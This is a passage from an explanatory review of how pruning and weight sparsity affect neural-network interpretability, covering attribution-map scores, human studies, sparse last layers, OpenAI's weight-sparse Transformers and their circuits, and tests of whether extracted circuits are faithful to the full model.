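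*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* compares attribution maps with outlines people drew around the objects. One score is the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the outline. If a map's attribution totals 10 and 7 of that falls inside the outline of a fish, the score is 0.7. The paper prunes with learning-rate rewinding, which never returns the weights to earlier values.

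ResNet-18 had a "sweet spot" at 15% sparsity, where accuracy and the scores both improved, and ResNet-50 had one at 25.8%. Under heavier pruning, the scores for these convolutional networks stayed level or rose while accuracy fell. This pattern did not generally hold for the vision transformers tested.

Such scores assume that a good map marks the object. If a network recognizes fish by the water around them, an accurate map will mark the water and get a low score. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a tench, a freshwater fish, first as a sturgeon and, after more pruning, as a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon. The maps increasingly marked the scales and the net in the picture, which helps explain the mistakes.

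### What people make of the maps

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) used people instead of formulas to test pruned networks. They pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16, also on Imagenette, and fine-tuned the remaining weights from their trained values, so these networks were not lottery tickets. People recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed 37,500 tasks in total.

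In the most objective experiment, people saw only the 10% of an image that Grad-CAM marked as most important, and had to name the class or say that they could not. Each network received 2,500 answers:

| Share of convolutional weights left | Correct | Wrong | "Don't know" or "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 50% | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
| 25% | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
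| 12.5% | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 3.1% | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

The advantage over the dense network at 50%, which Merkle and colleagues see as a sweet spot, is only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 and could easily be chance. The drop of about four percentage points at 25% is more convincing.

The effect also varied greatly by class. With half the weights left, correct answers rose from 90.0% to 95.2% for dogs but fell from 88.0% to 80.4% for parachutes. With a quarter left, they fell to 71.2% for parachutes. Both drops were the largest of any class. This matters for Suwal and colleagues' result because they saw concepts lose their coherence in the parachute class, and other classes may be less sensitive to pruning.

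In another experiment, people saw two heat maps of the same image and rated which network's decision was more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average preference between any two networks was at most 0.03. Agreement between raters was 0.09, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. The network that kept an eighth of its weights had the best overall rating, yet it did slightly worse than the one that kept half when people compared the two directly. These differences are too small to give much reason to prefer any of the networks.

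Both experiments test whether the maps look sensible to people, not whether people can use them to predict what the network will do with a new image.

### A sparse last layer

People became much better at such predictions when researchers made only a network's last layer sparse. This layer adds up the features computed by the earlier layers, with one weight for each combination of feature and class. In ResNet-50, every ImageNet class has 2,048 such weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the other layers of the trained network and fitted a new last layer by minimizing

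loss + λ · [α Σ|β| + ½(1 − α) Σβ²],

where the sums run over the layer's weights β. The penalty on absolute size pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. About 20 to 30 features per class were enough to come close to the original accuracy.

To see how much of a decision the most important features account for, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy again using only the features with the largest weights. They kept ten for photographs and five for a version of BERT that detects toxic comments:

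| Task | Dense layer, all features | Dense layer, top features | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on the comments. The top five features of the dense layer therefore reveal almost nothing about its decisions, whereas the top five features of the sparse layer account for nearly all of that layer's decisions.

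Wong and colleagues then asked people to predict an image classifier's behaviour. Participants saw pictures illustrating five of the features behind a class, with the features' weights but without the class name. They then had to choose which of three photographs the network scored highest for that class. They chose correctly in 63.02% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, while guessing would give 33.33%. The result also held when the highest-scoring photograph did not show the class, so people were predicting the network's answer and not just recognizing the object.

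The sparse layer also helped Wong and colleagues find a fault. An earlier version of the comment classifier had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to remove this bias. In the retrained model, such words made up 43% of the words illustrating the features for non-toxic comments, so the model seemed to have acquired the opposite bias. To check, the researchers added the word "christianity" to toxic comments. In one example, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, changing the classification to non-toxic. The printed examples all started just above the threshold of 0.5, so a small change was enough, but the classification changed as the researchers had predicted from the model's features.

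The features in this study come from a dense network and are the same whether the last layer is dense or sparse, so sparsity did not make individual features clearer. It may have helped because people had far fewer features to consider. This is good evidence for the argument that sparse weights leave less to read, but it doesn't show whether pruning the earlier layers would help.

### Local filters and wiring diagrams

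Each connection in a network's first layer starts at a pixel, so a mask there can be readable by itself, as it was in Han and colleagues' digit classifier. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) examines a more detailed pattern, the local image filters that emerge in fully connected networks under IMP. Units in these networks can take input from any pixel, while those in convolutional layers are designed to take input from one small patch. When a mask leaves a unit with only neighbouring pixels, the same local connectivity has emerged through training.

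In an informal experiment from 2020, researchers tried to draw a whole network as a wiring diagram. Their digit classifier had two hidden layers of 32 units, 26,432 weights and an accuracy of over 95%. They used the lottery ticket procedure to reduce it to 539 weights, 2% of the original number, which lowered accuracy to 90.5%. The diagram had a node for every step of the calculation. It still had 963 nodes and 1,173 connections, and the researchers could learn little from it.

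They improved it by drawing the input weights of each first-layer unit as a 28 by 28 pixel picture, with positive weights in green and negative weights in red. Some pictures showed recognizable shapes, while others looked like randomly scattered pixels. The later layers remained hard to follow.

Then they left the first layer unpruned and removed more weights from the other two. This network kept 95% of its weights, because the first layer holds 25,088 of them, and was more accurate, at 93.5%. It was also much easier to read, because its later layers had several times fewer connections than those of the network with 539 weights.

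The total number of weights is misleading here because a person does not read all weights in the same way. The 784 weights between the image and a hidden unit form one picture, which takes about as long to look at whether 10 of them are nonzero or all 784. Pruning the first layer therefore saves the reader little effort, but it removes information that the network could use. Connections between hidden units do not form a picture, so a reader has to trace each one separately, and each one pruned makes the diagram simpler. The dense pictures made it less clear what each first-layer unit detects, but it was much easier to see how the network used those units' outputs.

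The simpler diagram showed that the network gave the digit 2 the same score for every image, so it answered "2" whenever the scores for all the other digits were low enough. It rejected 0 for an image of a 1 because the image had ink in the middle. Most first-layer units seemed to rule digits out instead of recognizing them.

Two units helped distinguish a 7 from a 1 by detecting ink at the very bottom of the image. Both digits reach downward, but the foot of a 7 may end up lower because MNIST places each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the image, and a 7 has most of its ink near the top. If this explanation is right, the network should make more mistakes on digits positioned differently, but the experiment didn't include that test.

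The researchers also pruned a network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. The diagram showed that the network did not use the cart's velocity, yet it still achieved the maximum score. As with the digits, people already knew what the inputs meant, which made the connections to those inputs easy to interpret.

The method works poorly for convolutional networks. A small one pruned to 187 weights was 80% accurate on the digits, but the diagram for a single output had 1,659 nodes. Because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, each weight in the first layer is used in 676 multiplications. The diagram has to show every use, so it can be large even when few weights remain.

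## Language models trained with sparse weights

The digit classifiers with the wiring diagrams were trained with dense weights and then had most of them pruned. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead kept a language model's weights sparse during training, so it had to find solutions that need few connections. They wanted to make circuits easier to understand, not to make models smaller or faster. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026.

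### Training under a limit on the number of weights

The models are small Transformers similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They learn to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in Python code written by two larger OpenAI models. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. Attention heads and blocks of neurons called MLPs read from these channels and add their results back. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels.

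Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the weights with the largest absolute values stay, and the rest become zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.

Suppose a matrix has three weights, 0.50, −0.02 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. If an update changes the weights to 0.49, −0.01 and 0.03, the third is kept and the second is set to zero.

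The model starts with all its weights, and the share that are nonzero then falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% in the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so they raised the rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of nonzero weights. Cutting L to a hundredth raises this factor tenfold. They also let every neuron keep at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop contributing altogether.

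The model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at each point where it reads, processes or writes them. This mild limit helped, but a stricter one made the models worse for a given circuit size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of limiting activations alone. An earlier design made neurons compete so that only a few were strongly active, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified them again.

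One part of the model is dense by design. This part is a table that records how likely each token is to follow any other. A person can read the table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

### Why this is not a lottery ticket

Like iterative magnitude pruning, the method keeps the largest weights, but the mask can change at every step and weights are never reset to earlier values. Nobody trained the final subnetwork alone from its starting values, so the experiments don't test whether those values helped it learn. Unlike a winning ticket, the sparse models don't have to match the performance of a dense network of the same size, and they are less capable than one.

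RigL is the most similar of the earlier methods because it also replaces weak connections during training, but it starts sparse, while these models start dense. Gao and colleagues report that removing weights gradually made training much easier, which would fit Gadhikar and Burkholz's finding that spare weights help a network correct its signs. But Gao and colleagues also reached a similar final loss with schedules that removed weights within the first few steps, so a long dense phase may not be essential.

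### Learning which nodes a task needs

A sparse model is still too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different operations.

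For each task, every node gets an adjustable number, and the node stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The search applies mean ablation to all the other nodes. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimize

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept),

where a larger λ favours smaller circuits. As in edge-popup, the true gradient is zero because the choice is all or nothing. The backward pass therefore treats the abrupt switch as a smooth curve, which gives a usable gradient.

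Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct continuation, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The same nodes have to work for every example of the task and at every position in the text. They stress this because some other methods produce a new circuit for each prompt.

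They tuned the search separately for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each. They also rescaled the circuit's final scores because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, but said it was unclear whether rescaling is justified in general.

A search this thorough could assemble a circuit that gives the right answers but isn't the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the model with only the circuit ablated. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model does depend on those nodes. In a later replication, Drori argued that the circuits may still be unfaithful.

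### Circuit size and capability

Gao and colleagues compare models by the geometric mean of their circuits' edge counts over the 20 tasks, which keeps one large circuit from dominating the average. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

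Equal loss is an important condition, because limiting the weights makes a model of a given size worse. They found that the outcome depends on what changes and what stays the same:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

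The second row is the most encouraging result for the argument from superposition. Widening the model adds room for features and also increases the number of positions where training can place nonzero weights. Doubling the total number of weights adds roughly one bit of choice per nonzero weight, so a model with a million nonzero weights gains about a million bits.

There is a limit to this so far. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

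Another of their measurements gave a different result for sparsity. They replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch to test whether it matters how strongly a node is active or only whether it is active. Circuits generally worked better with these switches in wider models, but also in models with more nonzero weights, which have larger circuits. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the sparsest models need not have the simplest nodes.

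### The circuit that closes a string

The model should complete `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. The circuit for this choice has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw in full.

It relies on an attention head, which computes a query at the current token and a key at each token up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token gets. The head outputs an average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention.

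In the first step, two neurons in the first MLP process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it serves as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. In the second step, a later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the quotation mark.

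Suppose that the match is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. Attention is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the match, which gives:

| Token | Match of query and key | Attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening mark, double | 5 | 88% | 1 |
| Opening mark, single | 5 | 88% | −1 |
| Each other token | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |

The head outputs 0.88 for a double quotation mark and −0.88 for a single one, and the sign of the output decides which closing mark the model predicts.

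The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and 9 of these make up the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. One of its nodes also has the same meaning throughout the training text, being positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose that node as a good example, and not all nodes are as clear.

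### The circuit that counts brackets

In a second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives every token about the same attention, so its output is the average of these marks over the text so far. The model uses that average as its estimate of nesting depth.
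3. A second head compares the estimate with a threshold and calls for two closing brackets if it is higher.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. If an opening bracket adds 1 and the threshold is 0.075, for example, the circuit behaves like this:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
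| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues produced both kinds of mistake in their model. Long lists caused mistakes in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit, and the mistakes varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average. The explanation therefore held on inputs outside the original task.

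Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but the shared failure doesn't prove this, because a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

The published diagram of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than what the model does. Gao and colleagues removed some nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate. For example, they left out an attention layer that amplifies the estimate of depth. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, though they found evidence that this layer repeats what another one does. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

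The researchers understood a third circuit only partly. When code assigns a set or a string to a variable called `current`, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When `current` appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type.

### Cost, mixed meanings and scale

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the circuits for dense blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think even purpose-built chips could not make sparse models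 as efficient as dense ones, because moving single weights to the right place takes extra wiring. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Many nodes also still carry more than one concept, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. A public viewer for one of the models shows a neuron whose strongest positive activations occur at the Python keyword `for` and whose strongest negative ones occur at the function `sorted` (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Lin and colleagues say that the release has not been fully validated. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might separate such concepts, but that a little superposition may be useful to a model in itself.

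All the results come from small models and simple choices between two continuations. A circuit extracted for complicated behaviour in a more capable model would be enormous, and people might need other AI systems to interpret it. Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Their goal is a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers could study these for patterns to look for in larger dense models. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the method's main limitations.

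### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim asked whether one explanation of a weight can hold for all the text a model processes. Their standard, which Lin and colleagues quote, is whether someone can write short Python code that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

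They automated the search for such explanations:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 conditions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".
3. Test each condition by switching the weight on and off.
4. Test the best condition again on new text.

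Let D be the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Then restore the weight only where the condition is true, and let D₁ be the rise that remains. Finally, restore it only where the condition is false, and let D₂ be the rise that remains. The score is the smaller of

1 − D₁/D and D₂/D.

Suppose D is 0.0010, D₁ is 0.0001 and D₂ is 0.0008. The first number is 0.9, so restoring the weight where the condition is true recovers 90% of its effect. The second is 0.8, so restoring it everywhere else recovers only 20%. The score is therefore 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. The condition must not be true at more than half of all positions, and a random condition that is true at half of them would score about 0.5.

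Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared four models: the Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if it passed on new text and its score was also reliably above that of an uninterpretable weight:

| Model | Weights | Robustly interpretable, of nonzero weights |
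|---|---|---|
| Python model | Sparse | 15% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

Other figures from the same project are higher. An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These figures include every weight that passed a single check on new text. The later summary gives 12% to 31% for sparse models. Since one of the two robust rates is below 12%, that range must also come from a less strict test.

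The stricter test matters most for dense models. When the researchers scored the weights on ten separate samples of text, about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights in the sparse models was stable across samples. In Pythia-70m only 47% was stable, so whether a weight passed depended largely on which text they used.

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The other models also differ in training data, and Python code may be easier to describe with short rules. Even between the story models, the difference may partly reflect the size of each weight's effect. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one has a small effect that is hard to distinguish from noise.

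The rates also depend on what the conditions can express. For example, one weight in the quote-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best condition based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but allowing conditions to refer to tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the ranking of the four models.

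Explaining weights can also reveal more than explaining the neuron they belong to. One neuron in the Python model detects numbers. Its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a distinction the label "detects numbers" omits. However, the method describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

These results are for models trained to be sparse, but the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model to follow the computation of an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP block, a "bridge" translates between the two models' activations, using an encoder to map dense to sparse and a decoder to map sparse to dense.

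Training makes the bridge's translations accurate and also tests them by combining the two models. Either the dense or the sparse model runs up to some block, the bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the calculation. The result should match the dense model's own prediction. A model with four layers has eight such blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures of the two. To save computation, Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch models once.

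With the bridge, researchers can use a readable channel of the sparse model to change the dense one. Suppose a channel's activation is 2 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one. Going from double to single changes the activation by −4. Multiplying −4 by the bridge's weights for that channel gives the change to make in the dense model's activations so that it treats a double mark as single.

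Gao and colleagues tried this in a four-layer dense model. Changing the type of quotation mark sharply raised the probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed a channel that shows whether a line began with a word such as `while` or `if` and so should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

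This shows that the dense model uses information that the sparse channel helps to locate. It doesn't show that the dense model processes that information through the same small circuit. The researchers also picked the channels in both examples by hand. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a large model can do.

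### Rewriting dense weights as sparse ones

Bridges still require training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite each weight matrix of a dense model as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB.

This replaces a single matrix with two, with a layer of new units between them. A determines which inputs each unit reads, and B determines which outputs it writes to. For example, a unit might read two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1 and write to one output with a weight of 2. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the unit's activation is 2 − 1 = 1, and it adds 2 to the output. The unit has three edges, and researchers can ablate it like any other node.

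Two sparse matrices usually can't reproduce a dense one exactly, so the method fixes the number of nonzero entries and searches for the A and B that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text, adjusting one while holding the other constant. It can also work from the weights alone, which keeps the result closer to the original matrix but preserves the model's behaviour less well at high sparsity.

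Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They compared sparse decomposition with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using few active features, and with a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits weights into components. At equal accuracy, sparse decomposition used less than 1% as much text as these methods, and its circuits needed fewer edges to preserve performance on a task. The original version of Goodfire's method never became accurate enough for this comparison, so the researchers used a version with a different training objective.

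Sparsity, and not just the extra layer of units, makes the circuits smaller. Two exact decompositions of the matrix with dense A and B needed more edges.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because the errors add up from layer to layer. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries repaired much of the damage. Yan and colleagues compared the result with a model that they trained from scratch with sparse weights:

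| Model | Nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 26.8 million | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2, fine-tuned | 26.8 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Trained with sparse weights | 26.8 million | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

Anyone who already has a dense model needs less text, but the table does not count the text used to train GPT-2 originally. The table also omits the most readable models of Gao and colleagues, in which one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models in the table have about a third as many nonzero weights as GPT-2's original matrices, and the sparse-trained model had no limit on its activations.

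On two of four language tasks, the two approaches gave circuits of similar size. On the other two, ablating the circuit of the model trained with sparse weights either barely lowered the model's score or raised it, so the search had not found nodes that the model depended on. Ablating the circuits from the decomposed GPT-2 did harm its performance on all four tasks.

There is less evidence that people can understand the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units for a number-comparison task and labelled them from the text that activated them most, without using examples of the task. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The units can also influence one another when their outputs pass through the same neuron, so explaining each one separately may miss part of what they do together.

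## Tests of whether small circuits reflect the model's own computation

Gao and colleagues extracted their circuits by optimizing a mask over a trained model. The same kind of optimization can make an untrained network classify photographs, with the mask supplying the method. A mask optimized over a trained language model might likewise select a small set of nodes that gives the right answers through a computation the full model doesn't perform.

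In the 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues say they validate the circuits "with considerable rigor", but their ablation test shows only that the model depends on the circuits' nodes. It doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

### Repeating the experiment

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale, in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. He trained one dense and three sparse Transformers on simple stories. Each had two layers, and the sparse ones kept between 1/64 and 1/500 of their weights. He then searched for circuits for three tasks:

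| Task | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | "he" or "she" |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
| Question mark | "why do you want that key?" | A question mark or a full stop |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is rougher than the original because the four models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

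The circuits also looked readable. In the question-mark circuit, one value node is positive for words such as "why" and "do" and negative for pronouns, and the attention head gives more weight to earlier words. Suppose the node's value is 1 for "do" and −1 for "you", and the head gives 60% of its attention to the first word and 40% to the second. "Do you" then yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which indicates a question, and "you do" yields −0.2. Drori suspects that this explanation is incomplete, because attention decreases only roughly with position. The explanation also rests on the pruned model's activations, which often differed from the full model's.

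### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No story continues like that, so training would not have taught the model this task. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the "correct" word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

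Part of the nonsense circuit may reflect the model's own computation, since the model does distinguish male from female names. But the link from gender to "is" and "when" must come from the mask. A mask can encode much more information than that link requires. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 of them, so the choice could carry up to 291 bits of information. Specifying which of two words follows each of ten names takes only 10 bits.

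Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. Such tasks could serve as a baseline, since a circuit is better evidence about a model if it is much smaller than the circuits for nonsense tasks of the same form. The pronoun circuit does fairly well by that standard, but a 30-node circuit for a task of similar difficulty would be very weak evidence.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

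In the full model, one attention head locates the name when the model chooses a pronoun. The extracted pronoun circuit includes this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. If the value is 1 at the name and 0 at six other tokens, the head outputs 1/7, or about 0.14, which is weak but enough to identify the gender. The full model must work differently because its attention isn't uniform, and the circuit omits the step that locates the name.

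Some nodes also changed their meaning when the search removed the nodes around them:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, two names | Shows the gender of the first name | At the last word, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output, question mark | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last word, does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

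The change in the first row is mild, since the node's activation is higher for male names in both cases. The other two changes are more serious. An explanation that calls the MLP node a question detector is correct for the circuit but wrong for the model.

Drori's last test looked at how circuits behave on inputs that the search had not used. In the two-name task, every example given to the search had one male and one female name. Two rules fit such examples equally well:

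| Rule | "when leo …, mia urged" | "when leo …, alex urged" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the gender of the first name | "him", correct | "him", correct |
| Choose the opposite of the second name's gender | "him", correct | "her", wrong |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and orders of examples, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender, so they had implemented the wrong rule.

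Adding same-gender examples to the search would remove this ambiguity, but a researcher who doesn't yet know how the model works can't foresee every pair of rules that the examples fail to separate. It is safer to test the finished circuit on new kinds of input and compare it with the full model, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists for their bracket circuit. That test supports their account of the circuit in a way that its low task loss could not.

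### Layer normalization

Small circuits have another advantage that has little to do with how the model works. Transformers rescale their activations at several points, including just before they compute their predictions. In its simplest form, this layer normalization divides every number in the residual stream by the root mean square of all *d* of them:

xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

This keeps activations at a steady size during normal use. But when a search removes most nodes, the residual stream shrinks, the divisor shrinks with it, and the few remaining contributions become larger. Take a stream with four channels, in which the first favours the correct answer:

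| | Before normalization | Divisor | First channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2, 4, −4, 8 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Circuit | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |

The circuit writes only a quarter as much to the first channel as the full model does, but ends up with a signal two and a half times as strong. In the full model, many nodes may each contribute a little to the answer. A circuit can keep only a handful of these nodes because normalization can amplify their contributions enough to compensate for the missing ones.

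Drori confirmed that the residual stream was smaller in pruned models. He then ran the full model on each batch of examples, saved its divisors and used them in the circuit, as in the last row of the table. Reaching a given task loss then required much larger circuits, so part of the original circuits' small size had come from the amplification.

Fixing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits faithful, though. Circuits found this way did better on names of the same gender in a model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in a model with 1,024. He had tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings for all 100 runs, so one model may have had better settings by chance.

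### Masks on random models

Drori varied the task to see what the search could invent. It is also possible to keep the task and replace the model with a random one. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this with BERT. They learned masks over its weights, together with a small classifier on top, for three language tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical relations between words, and finding names of people, places and organizations. They repeated the search after giving BERT's layers new random weights, and again after also randomizing its embeddings:

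| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The score of 93.4 for parts of speech is weak evidence that BERT's layers had learned grammar, because random layers score only six points less. They score so well because many words nearly always have the same part of speech and the embeddings already identify the word. The evidence is much stronger for grammatical relations, where the gap is over 32 points.

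Cao and colleagues also trained an ordinary small network on BERT's outputs and concluded that their masks were less able than this network to learn a task from scratch. Their results clearly support this only for recognizing names when all of BERT's weights were random, where the masks scored 30.8 and the small network scored 53.3. For identifying grammatical relations when only the weights in BERT's layers were random, the two scored about the same.

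In trained BERT, the remaining weights were concentrated in particular layers. The weights kept for identifying parts of speech were lowest, those for grammatical relations were higher, and those for names were higher still. When the layers were random, the remaining weights were spread evenly. We can therefore learn something about a trained model from a mask, provided that the same search gives a different result on a random model.

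A commenter in the discussion of Drori's post argued that working subnetworks in random networks are no reason to distrust circuits in trained ones. The commenter's analogy was that someone who searches enough random bits of metal will find one that works as a screw, but we can still learn what a real screw is for from its shape. The commenter also took these subnetworks to be ordinary lottery tickets, but withdrew that point after a reply that lottery tickets are trained and these subnetworks were not. The screw analogy doesn't depend on the withdrawn point. Finding working subnetworks in a random network shows that success at the task is not enough to tell a real circuit from an invented one, but it doesn't show that the circuits found in trained networks are invented.

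### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by scoring how closely a circuit follows the full model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on details of the test. Their main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it should predict "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name:

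100 × (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") / (full model's score for "Mary" − its score for "John").

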